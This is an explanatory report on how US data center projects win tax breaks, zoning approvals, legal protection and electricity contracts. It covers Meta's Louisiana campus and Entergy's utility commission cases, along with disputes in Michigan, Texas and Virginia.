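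| Permanent jobs assumed | Where the number comes from | Tax break per job | Per job per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | State announcement, December 2024 | $6.6 million | $330,000 |
| 326 | Projection by Grow NELA, a regional development group | $10.1 million | $506,000 |
| 300 | Hiring goal in the PILOT | $11 million | $550,000 |

These figures measure what the exemption is worth to Meta per job, which equals the state's loss only if Meta would have come anyway. If Meta would otherwise have built in Texas, Louisiana would have collected nothing on the GPUs, and its cost would be what it spends on roads, schools and other services for the project. The table also leaves out more than 1,000 indirect jobs and the construction jobs, which Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana* projected would peak at 5,000. If the state's estimate of 1,500 direct and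 indirect jobs is right, the exemption comes to $2.2 million per job.

The cost per job is so high because the subsidy grows with spending while the job requirement stays fixed. The smallest qualifying project would receive about $19 million for 50 jobs, or $382,000 each. A campus that spends a hundred times as much on chips receives a hundred times the subsidy, but the sales tax law still requires it to promise only 50 jobs.

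The project has also grown since the state announced it. In December 2024, Meta said it would spend $10 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that by October 2025, Meta had a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop the campus for up to $27 billion. In July 2026, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* announced a campus of 5 gigawatts, up from an earlier projection of just over 2. The estimate of $3.3 billion predates that expansion. Because the law has no cap, the tax break can grow with the campus without another vote by legislators.

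Richland Parish has gained from the construction. An ordinance directs the 1 percent local sales tax to bonuses for school employees, and some teachers received more than $50,000, close to the average teacher's yearly salary in Louisiana. A local bus company grew from 40 coaches to 102. Rents have also risen. The gains depend on how long Meta keeps building and buying, and a director of the parish chamber of commerce acknowledged that sales tax at this level "may be somewhat temporary".

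### Where local governments do well

Loudoun County, Virginia, at the center of the world's largest data center market, is the usual example of a local government that has profited, collecting hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the industry. JLARC found that data centers supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of each locality's total revenue in five Virginia localities with relatively mature markets.

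Much of this money comes from a yearly tax on business equipment, including servers. A county that taxes servers gains revenue each time the owner replaces old ones with more valuable ones, and the same turnover makes a sales tax exemption expensive. In Virginia, the state gives up its sales tax while the county keeps its property tax, so the county can gain a lot while paying little of the subsidy. Louisiana's law also exempts data centers from local sales tax, and Meta's PILOT cuts local property tax. In the Fiscal Office's example, local governments lose more than the state does. Although Loudoun's success is a good argument for taxing servers, it is therefore a poor guide to what Richland will collect.

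Counties in Virginia also compete with one another. JLARC found that some had greatly reduced their tax rates on computer equipment to attract data centers, which lowers the revenue they collect from any that come. It thought economically distressed places could benefit from the revenue but would often struggle to attract the industry, because many lack power, large flat sites or nearby customers. These places may have a better chance with AI training, which does not need to be close to users. Richland Parish, a poor rural area with a large site, is an example.

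JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs statewide and adds $9.1 billion a year to Virginia's economy, mostly through construction. The sales tax exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or about $12,500 per job, far below the figures for Hyperion. But the 74,000 jobs include construction workers and suppliers, and the calculation attributes all of them to the exemption. A typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers once it opens.

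Most of the economic benefit comes during construction, but a full exemption continues to subsidize replacement servers afterward. JLARC offered the legislature the options of extending the exemption beyond its expiry in 2035, letting it lapse, or replacing it with a partial exemption until 2050. The legislature could also attach conditions on energy use and other effects. Companies told JLARC that they plan over 15 to 20 years, so a change would influence where they build well before it took effect.

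The cost has since risen quickly. Angelo puts it at $1.9 billion a year in Virginia and $2.6 billion in Georgia, and reports that the Texas estimate rose from $150 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion a year. Only 11 states disclose which companies receive the tax breaks. Legislators in at least 28 states have proposed substantial changes, and nine states, including Virginia, have considered bills to repeal their exemptions.

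## Contracts, lawsuits and state laws that limit later decisions

A state that repeals its sales tax exemption for data centers may have to keep honoring it for companies that already hold a contract. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair the obligation of contracts, and Wisconsin's recruiting agency used a contract to give Meta's shell company in Beaver Dam its exemption. An ordinary council vote protects a developer much less, because the next council can repeal it. A developer about to borrow billions of dollars therefore has good reason to want stronger protection.

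### When the right to build becomes fixed

A developer with vested rights can finish a project under the rules in force when the government accepted its application or issued its permit, whatever officials decide later. States differ on when rights vest. In most states, a developer must hold a valid permit and have spent substantial money in reliance on it. Virginia requires a significant official act, such as a rezoning, followed by good-faith reliance and substantial spending. Texas is more favorable to developers and generally applies the rules in force on the day of the first permit application.

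The doctrine protects families building garages as well as technology companies. Without it, a council could approve a campus, wait until the foundations were laid and then threaten to rezone the land unless the owner paid more. But it also sets a deadline for officials to change their minds, and residents who learn about a data center late may have missed it. Many zoning codes don't mention data centers, so a council often writes its first rules in response to a project that the rules won't apply to.

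This limits what a moratorium can do. On March 3, 2026, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, voted unanimously to pause new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for 180 days. The old rules still applied to two projects already in permitting, an expansion by the data center company DC Blox and an "AI Factory" planned by the cloud company Nebius. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications for data centers and battery storage but exempted another Nebius project that was under review. Miklian observes that a permit application gives residents something concrete to organize against but also puts the project beyond the reach of a pause on new applications. The two cities might lawfully have paused these projects too, since an application under review does not create vested rights in every state, but that would have invited a lawsuit. Both pauses gave residents time to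 debate future data centers but did not help those who wanted to stop the projects already under review.

### Contracts that freeze the rules

In a development agreement, a local government promises to apply its current land use rules to a project for a set number of years, and the developer promises money, roads or other improvements in return. In an abatement contract, the government makes a similar promise about taxes. A community benefit agreement sets out what the developer will do for the host community. One document often combines all three.

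Few of these contracts are easy to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes a search that used news stories and records requests. It also explains that an ordinance goes through public comment and applies to every data center, while a contract covers one project and usually gives the public fewer chances to comment. The Federation's later *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements and calls all of them executed, although some terms in St. Louis still seem to be under negotiation.

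In the most explicit trade, Frederick County, Maryland, agreed to freeze its zoning laws during construction, and the developer agreed to pay more than $110 million for schools, parks, a fire engine and other projects. If the county reduces the permitted density or restricts the use of the land, that counts as an "Impairing Action" and an automatic breach of the contract. The developer's own deadlines stop running until the county reverses the action, and the developer can seek damages after 60 days. Residents had earlier sought a referendum on the county's 2,614-acre data center zone, but the Maryland Supreme Court blocked the vote because zoning ordinances are not subject to referendum. If voters elected a new council that promised to undo the zone, it would now have to consider the cost of breaking a contract.

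DeKalb, Illinois, appears to have received less for a similar promise. Ordinances and codes that the city adopts after approving the project apply to the developers only if they accept them, so the city can relax its rules for the project but cannot impose stricter ones. The Federation lists no financial contribution from the developers, and the city gives up half of its electricity tax on the project for 20 years. The agreement does include some improvements and a 100-foot setback from homes.

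The ten agreements differ most in whether anything happens when a company falls short.

| Subject | Stronger clause | Weaker clause |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Warrenton, Missouri: 35 jobs in each of two phases, paying $100,000 on average; a shortfall triggers extra payments | Marysville, Ohio: about 50 jobs by the end of 2036, which the contract calls a good-faith estimate |
| Payments | Lancaster, Pennsylvania: $20 million, with a letter of credit from a bank behind it | Pima County, Arizona: projected sums, which the developer pays at its sole discretion |
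| Water | Lancaster: no more than 20,000 gallons a day, with a closed-loop cooling system | Festus, Missouri: "advanced cooling technologies", with details left to a later plan |
| Noise | Frederick County: 55 decibels at the property line, where zoning would allow 70 | Lancaster: no decibel limit, and the city can complain only once every two years |
| Change of owner | Frederick County: the county must approve, and the duties pass to the new owner | Marysville: the developer can transfer the contract to an affiliate or buyer and be free of liability once it gives notice |

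The strong clauses contain a number that someone can check and a consequence that does not depend on the company's goodwill. The last row matters more than it may seem, because the company that signs may be a shell with few assets. The Warrenton and El Paso agreements both penalize a shortfall in jobs, so the Federation's summary is too harsh in saying that none of the agreements has binding employment requirements.

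A clawback clause makes a company return tax savings it has already received. Marysville has a good one, despite its weak job clause. If the data center stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to all of the taxes it waived for that year and the two before, and a lien on the property secures the debt. But each building is exempt from property tax for 15 years, so a company that closed in the twelfth year would repay at most three years of savings and keep the other nine.

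El Paso, Texas, avoids much of this problem by collecting the tax first and then rebating 80 percent of it. If the company breaks its promises, the city can reduce or stop the rebates instead of trying to recover taxes it never collected. But even a strict penalty does little here because the company promised little. It has to maintain 50 jobs and an $800 million investment in return for tax relief that the city and county together value at up to $550 million over all phases.

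Community payments also need to be compared with what the local government gives up. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer will put $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project, and the city will rebate an estimated $529 million in property taxes. The city would still keep the rest of what could be $1 billion in tax, so the deal may be good for Cedar Rapids, but the fund is a small part of it. Pima County's agreement for Project Blue has the advantage of offering no tax break, but it rules out a court order forcing the developer to meet its obligations. Disputes about the developer's renewable energy promise go to nonbinding mediation.

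The Federation recommends that governments grant tax breaks only if they can reopen the terms after five years, because nobody yet knows how the value of these buildings will change. Developers told Virginia's audit commission that they plan 15 to 20 years ahead, so they would resist. A county could compromise by fixing the tax terms for longer and leaving noise and water limits open to revision.

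### A refusal and a settlement in Saline Township

The board of Saline Township, Michigan, which has 2,277 residents, voted 4–1 on September 10, 2025, against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center proposed by the developer Related Digital. Two days later, the company and the landowners sued, arguing that the township practiced exclusionary zoning. In Michigan, that can include having an industrial category in the zoning code but no land zoned for it. The plaintiffs called the township's industrial category "mere window dressing" in their complaint, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

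The township's lawyers said the case would be difficult to win and warned that the landowners could add a claim for damages. They mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community in a zoning dispute. A judgment of that size would cost Saline Township about $22,000 per resident. Even at a one-in-twenty chance, the expected cost would be $2.5 million before legal fees. After a two-hour closed meeting, the board voted 4–1 to settle, with the township's supervisor, James Marion, opposed.

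The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that Related Digital would pay $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, keep noise to 55 decibels, and use no water for cooling. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and said the township would have had none of these protections if it had lost in court. He also hoped that having one industrial site would protect the township from further claims of exclusionary zoning. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the board should have asked for far more or not settled. The $14 million is about 0.2 percent of the project's reported $7 billion cost, although the company also expects to pay the township at least $1.6 million a year in tax.

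The judgment limited what residents could do. In January 2026 the board changed the zoning map to match it, and ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported that this blocked a referendum. Related Digital said the board had only updated the map to show what the court had already approved. Planet Detroit reported that a judge also refused to let Kathryn Haushalter, a nearby landowner, intervene in the settlement. She argued that the board had violated the state's open-meetings law by not voting in public to settle. By April, the developers had their financing and major construction was under way on the data center, which Oracle will use, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

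Saline Township's officials rejected the data center and most residents agreed with them, so the officials were not captured in any ordinary sense. Landowners are entitled to challenge zoning, and the township's code did have a weakness. But the township settled because of the size of the possible judgment, before any court had ruled on the argument. Lucas traced the trouble to the township's lack of industrial land, and other townships can learn from this. A township that sets aside a suitable site in advance, with conditions, can more easily refuse other sites.

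### Lawsuits and threats in Hood County

Texas counties can rarely refuse a development, but the legislature gave Hood County special powers in 1999 to protect the land that drains into Lake Granbury. The county, which has 62,000 people, therefore reviews a concept plan for large projects. By June 2026, developers had proposed eight data centers on more than 7,600 acres there, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

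In February the commissioners twice voted down a moratorium, 3–2. On the day of the first vote, Paul Bettencourt, a state senator from Houston, asked the attorney general to investigate counties that were seeking one. In March the commissioners unanimously cut the share of a site that buildings and pavement could cover from 50 percent to 10. Matt Long, who helped write the new rules, said the strategy for data centers was to make the rules strict enough "so none of them come". Vested rights protect developers from this kind of change, and an executive at the developer Pacifico Energy had reason to complain that the county kept changing the requirements.

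The commissioners then revoked their earlier approval of Pacifico's 862-acre Fort Spunky campus because a local water utility had refused to supply it. About three weeks later Pacifico sued for at least $250,000, claiming that the county had no power to deny the project over water. The suit was still pending in June. The county reversed itself more easily in January, when it withdrew a nonbinding letter supporting a tax waiver for a company that nobody would name. Because the letter was nonbinding, the company had no approval to defend in court.

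The developers of two more projects, Red and Yellow, sued because the commissioners had delayed voting on them. They argued that Texas law gives local governments 30 days to act on a development plan, so their plans had been approved automatically. KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026) reports that Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the case in July, agreeing with the county that the projects were not among the types of plan the law lists. The developers have appealed. *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*, from Texas Policy Research, a group that favors limited government, describes the ruling as mainly procedural. That seems right, because the judge decided that the deadline did not apply and left open whether the county could turn a project down.

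Although this lawsuit failed, an earlier threat to sue the county had succeeded. In January the county had approved the concept plan for Comanche Circle, a 2,100-acre campus, with conditions. On June 1 its developer, Ryan Hughes of Sailfish Investors, asked for approval without conditions and planned to sue if the county refused. Eight days later the commissioners agreed, 3–1. KERA News' *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting* (2026) reports that a commissioner and the county attorney pointed to nearby Hill County. Hill County had adopted a one-year moratorium in May and then faced a $100 million lawsuit from a developer. On June 4 it replaced the moratorium with a checklist for developers (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

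Fear of a lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the Comanche Circle vote. The county's outside lawyers advised that much of the engineering detail residents wanted belonged to the next stage, the site development plan, and the project still has to pass that review. It is also impossible to tell from these cases how often a refusal leads to a lawsuit, since they made the news because someone sued. In Coweta, Oklahoma, Beale simply dropped its project after the planning commission voted against it.

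Developers have sued larger or richer places too. Hexa Builders is seeking $300 million from Monroe Township, New Jersey, which denied its application and banned data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). Key (2026) reported in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* that two companies sued the Virginia county in December 2026 over separate denials. Loudoun earns enough from data centers to pay for a long defense, so its cases are more likely than Saline Township's to end with a ruling.

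### A voided approval in Prince William County

Residents can also sue, and in Prince William County, Virginia, they got one of the largest data center approvals in the country overturned. The Digital Gateway would have put 37 data centers on more than 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. In December 2023, after a 27-hour hearing, the county's board voted 4–3 to rezone the land. Two of the members who voted for it were near the end of their terms, according to the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group and one of the plaintiffs.

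The new board, which might never have approved the rezoning itself, inherited the outgoing majority's approval and the lawsuits against it. The county kept defending the rezoning for more than two years and spent $1.72 million, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

An earlier suit, over a 2022 change to the county's plan that prepared the way for data centers, failed when the courts rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the law required supervisors to weigh public comments, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026). In the later suits, the residents won on procedure by showing that the county had not properly advertised the 2023 hearing or made the text of the proposal available in time. On March 31, 2026, the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously declared the three rezonings void from the outset, as Potomac Local's *Digital Gateway Projects Halted* reported. A developer has little basis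 for claiming vested rights under an approval that was never valid.

In April the supervisors voted unanimously to stop defending the rezoning. One of the two developers, Compass, did not appeal further. The other, QTS, which had also proposed the campus in DeForest, Wisconsin, asked the Virginia Supreme Court to take the case. It withdrew on July 2 and ended the project, according to Reuters' *Blackstone's QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026).

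The court never said that the data centers were a bad idea, and in principle the county could have advertised the hearing correctly and voted again, but by then the board no longer wanted to. The law firm Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) warns developers that even a very large approval can fail if officials do not follow the notice rules closely. A developer that hurries a vote to beat a change of board runs that risk. Residents needed organized plaintiffs and more than two years of litigation, which few rural neighborhoods could manage.

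### Moving the decision to the state

A developer that expects a county to oppose its project may do better by going to a higher level of government. Preemption removes a lower government's power to make its own rules on a subject, and with it the local veto. A federal law overriding state AI laws would do the same to states. Fast-track permitting leaves the decision with the same bodies or a special office, but mostly reduces the time to study the project and object.

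The case for state rules is reasonable. Bettencourt warned of "a crazy patchwork quilt" of county regulations, and Texas Policy Research argues that companies investing billions need to know which rules apply. A state can also weigh regional benefits that one county has no reason to consider. But neighbors, unlike a legislator 250 miles away, bear the noise and the demand on water.

Developers can also choose to build where local government has less power. The Texas Tribune found that nearly half of the planned data centers in Texas are outside city limits, compared with 12 percent of existing ones. Texas cities have zoning power, and San Marcos used it to ban data centers in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control*). Land is also cheaper outside cities, so the shift does not prove that developers are avoiding regulation, though the lack of regulation clearly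 makes building easier.

West Virginia went furthest towards preemption. Under House Bill 2014, which Governor Patrick Morrisey proposed and the legislature passed in 2025, the state certifies large data centers and "microgrid" districts that generate their own power. Counties and cities cannot apply their zoning, noise or other land use rules to them, and the host county receives only 30 percent of the property tax from a certified data center. The governor's sponsorship suggests that state officials were at least as eager to attract data centers as the industry was to get the law passed.

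Fast-track approvals are easier to reverse. Louisiana's utility commission adopted a "Lightning" procedure that speeds up approval of power plants for very large customers. Pennsylvania removed AI data centers from its program for speeding up permits. Its governor, Josh Shapiro, has also announced an order that ties certain tax incentives to what data centers disclose about energy costs, community engagement and environmental protection, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

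Two states confirmed local authority over data centers in 2026. Florida's SB 484 lets local governments continue to regulate land development for data centers, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*. South Dakota's SB 135 goes further and protects local ordinances "limiting, prohibiting, or otherwise regulating" data centers, as quoted in Dakota Free Press' *Rhoden Signs Data Center Regs*. A county with a law like South Dakota's can cite it if a developer claims the county lacks the power to act, as the developer in Hill County did. The law would probably help less against a developer whose rights had already vested.

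State governments can also turn against the industry. New York Governor Kathy Hochul halted data center permits statewide by executive order in July 2026. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had celebrated his state's success in attracting AI infrastructure, but in August he called for a halt to grid approvals for data centers until the state could audit them, according to The Texas Tribune.

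## Electricity contracts and utility commissions

A developer with land, zoning and tax relief still can't open a data center without electricity, so a governor can stop data centers by halting grid approvals. In much of the United States, the developer has to buy that electricity from the one utility that serves the area, and the utility has its own reasons for wanting the deal.

### How a utility profits from a large customer

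State commissions set the rates of investor-owned utilities. A utility generally recovers what it spends on fuel and wages without a markup, and earns its profit on the money it invests in plants and lines. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant, borrowing half the money and raising the rest from shareholders. If the commission allows a 10 percent return on the shareholders' half, they earn $50 million in the first year, and less each year after that as customers pay off the plant. Entergy Louisiana expected to invest about $5 billion to serve the first stage of Meta's campus. With the same financing and rate of return, its shareholders would earn about $250 million in the first year.

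The utility and the developer therefore both want permission to build a lot, quickly. They still bargain over the price, but the utility can accept a lower one if its other customers will make up the difference. The developer also needs little influence of its own over the commission, because the utility appears before the commissioners throughout the year and will argue for the project.

### From private contract to public vote

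The utility and the customer first negotiate an electric service agreement in private. It sets the price, the amount of power, the contract length and the penalty for leaving early. If the utility needs new plants to supply that power, it applies to the commission for permission to build them. Entergy's application for Meta's campus concerned "service to a single customer for a project in North Louisiana", and the commission still listed it under that title on the day of the final vote.

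A utility usually asks the commission to keep the price and expected demand confidential, so they are blacked out in the public file. Anyone who wants the full version generally has to join the case and accept a protective order, which lets lawyers and experts use the documents in the case but forbids them to discuss the contents elsewhere. This is better than the NDA in Pima County because an opponent's expert can check the figures and question the utility about them, but the expert still can't share them with customers. Logan Burke, who directs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, said the Meta deal put customers "at the mercy of a nonpublic contract between two corporations".

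The developer may not have to take part in the case, since the utility is the applicant. In March 2025, the environmental law group Earthjustice asked the Louisiana commission to either make Meta and its subsidiary Laidley share information about the campus or dismiss Entergy's application. Until then, neither company had been required to join the case, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), one of the groups Earthjustice represented.

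Many large cases end in a settlement between the utility, the commission's staff and any other parties willing to sign. In Louisiana the signers were Entergy, the staff, the Sierra Club, Walmart and a renewable energy association. They filed the settlement on August 7, 2025, and the five elected commissioners approved it 4 to 1 thirteen days later, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). Opponents had asked for the vote to stay in October, as first planned, but Entergy wanted it in August.

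The commission approved three gas plants totaling 2,262 megawatts, at a cost of $3.2 billion, along with a transmission line and a substation. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports that Davante Lewis, the commissioner who voted no, asked at the hearing why Entergy had not invited bids for the plants, as it normally would have to. Larry Hand, Entergy's vice president for regulatory and public affairs, answered that "to get Meta and meet their timelines, we needed to move fast".

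Stigler expected the losers from a policy to stay quiet because each loses so little, but here some of the losers were large and well organized. About 28 industrial companies, among them Dow, ExxonMobil and Shell, warned that the data center would raise Entergy's electricity needs in Louisiana by roughly 30 percent and expose existing customers to "unprecedented risk". The vote went against them anyway, so what the commissioners wanted explains it better than public inattention does. Commissioner Foster Campbell, whose district includes the campus, said he was "for it 1,000%" because his part of the state needed investment.

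### How costs reach other customers

Suppose a utility builds a plant for one data center and has to collect $120 million a year for 30 years to pay for it. (Real payments start higher and fall over time.) The data center signs a 15-year contract, and the utility has a million other customers. If the data center pays only for the power it uses, and uses half of what it ordered, it pays $60 million a year. The commission will probably let the utility collect the remaining $60 million from the other customers, or $5 a month each. If the data center leaves, the other customers pay the whole $120 million, minus whatever the utility can earn by selling the power elsewhere.

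A utility can prevent much of this by requiring a minimum payment regardless of usage, and an exit fee equal to the minimum payments still due. It can write these terms into an individual contract or into a large-load tariff, a published schedule that applies to every customer above a certain size. The table shows what each of the other customers would pay per month, ignoring any resale of the power.

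| What the data center does | No minimum | 80 percent minimum | 100 percent minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all the power it ordered | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Uses half of it | $5 | $2 | $0 |
| Leaves after year 5 (cost in years 6 to 15) | $10 | $2 | $0 |
| Leaves after year 15 (cost in years 16 to 30) | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Even the strictest minimum bill ends when the contract does. Meta's first contract runs for 15 years, but the plants should last 30, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*. During the contract, other customers are fairly well protected if Meta uses less power than it planned, since the staff's consultants said the minimum bill covers "100% of the cost" of the three plants. They are less protected if Meta leaves early, because the exit fee does not cover the full cost of the project. Entergy and the commission's staff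 could not get Meta to agree to a fee that did. The contract is also with Laidley, Meta's subsidiary, although Entergy says it has a guarantee from the parent company.

After year 15, other customers depend on someone buying the power. That may well happen, because Entergy expects growing demand from gas export terminals, steel and petrochemicals. Hand told the commissioners that the deal would change a typical monthly bill by "plus or minus one dollar or so". Earthjustice objects that all customers will also pay for more than $500 million of transmission built solely for the data center. After Meta changed its financing for the campus, the groups asked the commission to examine whether the new arrangement made it easier to exit early, and the commission declined.

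Martin and Peskoe (2025), researchers at Harvard Law School, think that utilities in many states are shifting data centers' costs to other customers. For *Extracting Profits from the Public*, they reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings about data centers' rates. Much of their concern is with special contracts, which a utility negotiates with one customer in place of its published rates. Utilities compete to attract data centers, much as counties do, and according to S&P Global (2025), the paper found that these contracts typically set a price below the utility's cost. The utility can then try to recover the discount from its other customers when it next asks the commission to raise rates.

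The secrecy of the contracts limits what Martin and Peskoe can prove. They show that utilities have the motive and the means to shift technology companies' costs to the public, and they argue that special contracts "could be" doing so, but nobody outside the deals can calculate the amount. Harvard's summary of the paper makes the more definite claim that utilities are "forcing ratepayers to fund discounted rates for data centers".

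Utilities agree that large customers should pay for what they need. In March 2026 their trade group, the Edison Electric Institute, welcomed a Trump administration pledge that data centers would pay their "fair share", in *America's Electric Companies Partner to Protect Local Families & Small Businesses* (2026). Stronger evidence for the utilities comes from *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), a study by EPRI, the electric industry's research institute. EPRI found that the cost per unit of electricity falls as demand grows, and it found no sign that growth among businesses had systematically shifted costs to households. These findings are a good reason to doubt that data centers have raised bills everywhere. They are a weaker answer to Martin and Peskoe, because statewide averages can hide one discounted contract and the largest losses in the example come years later, when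 a customer leaves.

### Who wrote the motion

Hand, the Entergy executive, drafted Campbell's motion that the Louisiana commission adopted in August 2025. WBHM's *Tracked changes* (2026) reports that the Gulf States Newsroom obtained the original file, which lists Hand as its author. Hand emailed it to Campbell two days before the vote and wrote that he was sure Campbell would revise it as he saw fit. The text in the official minutes matches the draft almost word for word, including a passage about Campbell's 50 years in public service. Hand's text also commends the commission's staff for "imposing numerous protective conditions" in the settlement, which Entergy had signed.

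Carpenter and Moss's test calls for records of this kind, which rarely become public. But the draft probably didn't change Campbell's vote, since he was openly enthusiastic about the project. Lewis said parties to a case, including Entergy, routinely send him draft language, and he shares his own drafts to check dates and other facts. But he objects to utilities writing a commissioner's reasons and compliments, which he compared to "almost writing a press release for utilities".

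Hand also drafted a motion in March 2025 for a transmission project that would serve a Hyundai steel mill. In tracked changes, he replaced "maintaining affordable rates" with "ensuring cost-based, affordable rates". Daniel Tait of the Energy and Policy Institute, which is critical of utilities, thinks the added words could help Entergy in a later lawsuit over who pays, because courts tend to defer to commissions. This is speculation, since nobody has brought such a lawsuit.

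### The Lightning rule

In December 2025, the commission turned its quick approval for Meta into a standing procedure, again by 4 votes to 1, with Lewis opposed. Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan proposed it in support of an order by Governor Landry to speed up state approvals. He told News From The States that it would let the commission more easily repeat what it had done for Meta. Under the rule, as the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from December 17, 2025 Open Session* (2025) set it out, a utility can skip competitive bidding for a new plant if it proves that

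- it has a contract of at least 15 years, which the customer can renew, to supply power starting within five years;
- it would be short of power for that customer without the plant;
- the secretary of Louisiana Economic Development has confirmed in a letter that the customer is interested and that the power matters to it;
- the customer's fixed payments will cover at least half of the plant's fixed costs during the contract.

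The commission's staff must then aim for a vote within eight months. The commissioners can still reject a plant that does not serve the public interest, and opponents can still take part.

The last condition is much weaker than the terms Meta had accepted four months earlier. In the example above, half of the fixed costs for 15 years is $900 million, a quarter of the $3.6 billion the utility must collect over the plant's life. Coussan could reply that this is a minimum, and that other customers will use some of the power and so should pay for some of the plant. The letter is a stranger requirement, because it gives the opinion of the agency that recruited the customer weight in a regulator's decision.

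At the same meeting, Lewis asked the commission to begin work on general rules for very large customers, including minimum bills and limits on costs. The other commissioners postponed his proposal until January, so the commission adopted the faster procedure before considering the wider protections.

Burke complains that the Lightning rule appeared with little public input and no record of who drafted it. Three groups have asked a Baton Rouge court to stop the commission from using the rule, which they claim it adopted without telling the public (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). Burke and a representative of the industrial customers attended the December meeting, so at least some critics knew about the rule by then. Their attendance doesn't settle whether the public had proper notice, and poor notice was enough to void the rezoning in Prince William County.

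Entergy applied under the new procedure on March 25, 2026, for seven more gas plants to serve a second Meta data center. This time the contract, with a Meta subsidiary called Evest, runs for 20 years (WRKF, 2026). In April the commissioners agreed, 4–1, to vote in December, which Coussan called "enough time to make good policy" (Louisiana Radio Network, 2026). *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the first three plants has gone over its original budget. Residents had complained at the 2025 hearing that the deal did not cap construction costs.

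### Figures the commission did not ask for

Entergy relies on Meta's own figures for the campus's investment, jobs and electricity demand, without independent verification. Opponents of the seven plants asked for the records behind the figures, and on July 10, 2026, Melanie Verzwyvelt, the administrative law judge hearing the case, ordered Meta to hand them over. Meta argued that its method of calculating the figures was a trade secret. Verzwyvelt declined to reconsider and referred the dispute to the commissioners (WWNO, *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission*, 2026), who sided with Meta 3–1 on August 12 (McEwen, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*, 2026).

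The commission's decision not to see the evidence for the job and electricity figures is harder to defend than its earlier decisions. A protective order could have let experts check the figures while keeping Meta's methods from its rivals. Without the evidence, the commission has to accept the company's word on jobs, which were one of the main reasons for approving the first three plants, and on electricity demand, which determines how many more Entergy needs.

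On March 31, 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to utility regulators in all 50 states about secrecy around data centers. His letters for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked how many NDAs and other confidentiality requests regulators had received from data center companies, which companies had made them, and for copies of the agreements. He also asked whether regulators had met other obstacles to getting accurate information and whether they would publish any NDAs, with answers due by April 20. The question about other confidentiality requests covered the usual route, confidential filings, which may make an NDA with the commission unnecessary. The letters are requests from the subcommittee's senior minority member, not subpoenas. Four months later, Louisiana's commissioners let Meta withhold its records.

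### What the commission's staff won

The commission's staff have been tougher than its votes suggest. Entergy wants to buy Cottonwood, a 1,263-megawatt gas plant in Texas, and charge the cost to all its customers. Phillip May, Entergy's chief executive, said that "no single customer is driving this acquisition" and cited a 2023 forecast of a shortage starting in 2027. Lane Sisung, the staff's consultant, agreed that Entergy would eventually need more power, but testified that the size and timing of Meta's demand were "the principal drivers of the near-term shortfall". So even if Meta pays in full for the plants built for it, its demand can raise other customers' bills by making Entergy buy another plant sooner.

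On December 4, 2026, the parties filed a settlement in which Meta's subsidiaries, Laidley and Evest, would pay $331 million (Mckendry, 2026, *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*). The seller of the Cottonwood plant would cut its price by $100 million but recover $93 million of that by charging more for the second data center's equipment, which Evest would pay for through its electric bills. Laidley would put the other $238 million towards a different Entergy plant, in Westlake, Louisiana. In the first year, Cottonwood would add $3.60 a month to a typical household's bill instead of $7.27. Sisung expects the net cost to fall to 84 cents a month once Westlake opens, probably in 2030.

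The commissioners are due to vote on Cottonwood and the seven plants on December 16. The settlement is the result of ordinary bargaining, and the staff won substantial financial benefits for other customers. Still, $3.60 a month is well above the roughly $1 that Hand predicted in 2025, although his estimate covered only the first three plants.

Landry has also moved towards protecting customers. Since October, companies that want the state's sales tax exemption, which Hyperion already has, must submit written commitments in eight areas, including not adding to other customers' costs. Burke doubts that the state has a clear legal way to enforce these commitments.

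### Voters, legislatures and a governor push back

Georgia also elects its utility commissioners, and in November 2025 voters replaced two Republicans on the five-member commission with Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard after a campaign largely about electricity bills. This fits Culpepper's view that business loses influence once voters care about an issue. But the old commission approved a large set of new power plants in December, before the winners took office, and the remaining Republican majority later refused to reconsider. Environmental groups have gone to court to cancel at least 757 megawatts of those plants, which they argue Georgia Power has not shown it needs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Environmental groups take PSC to court over Georgia Power data center expansion* (2026).

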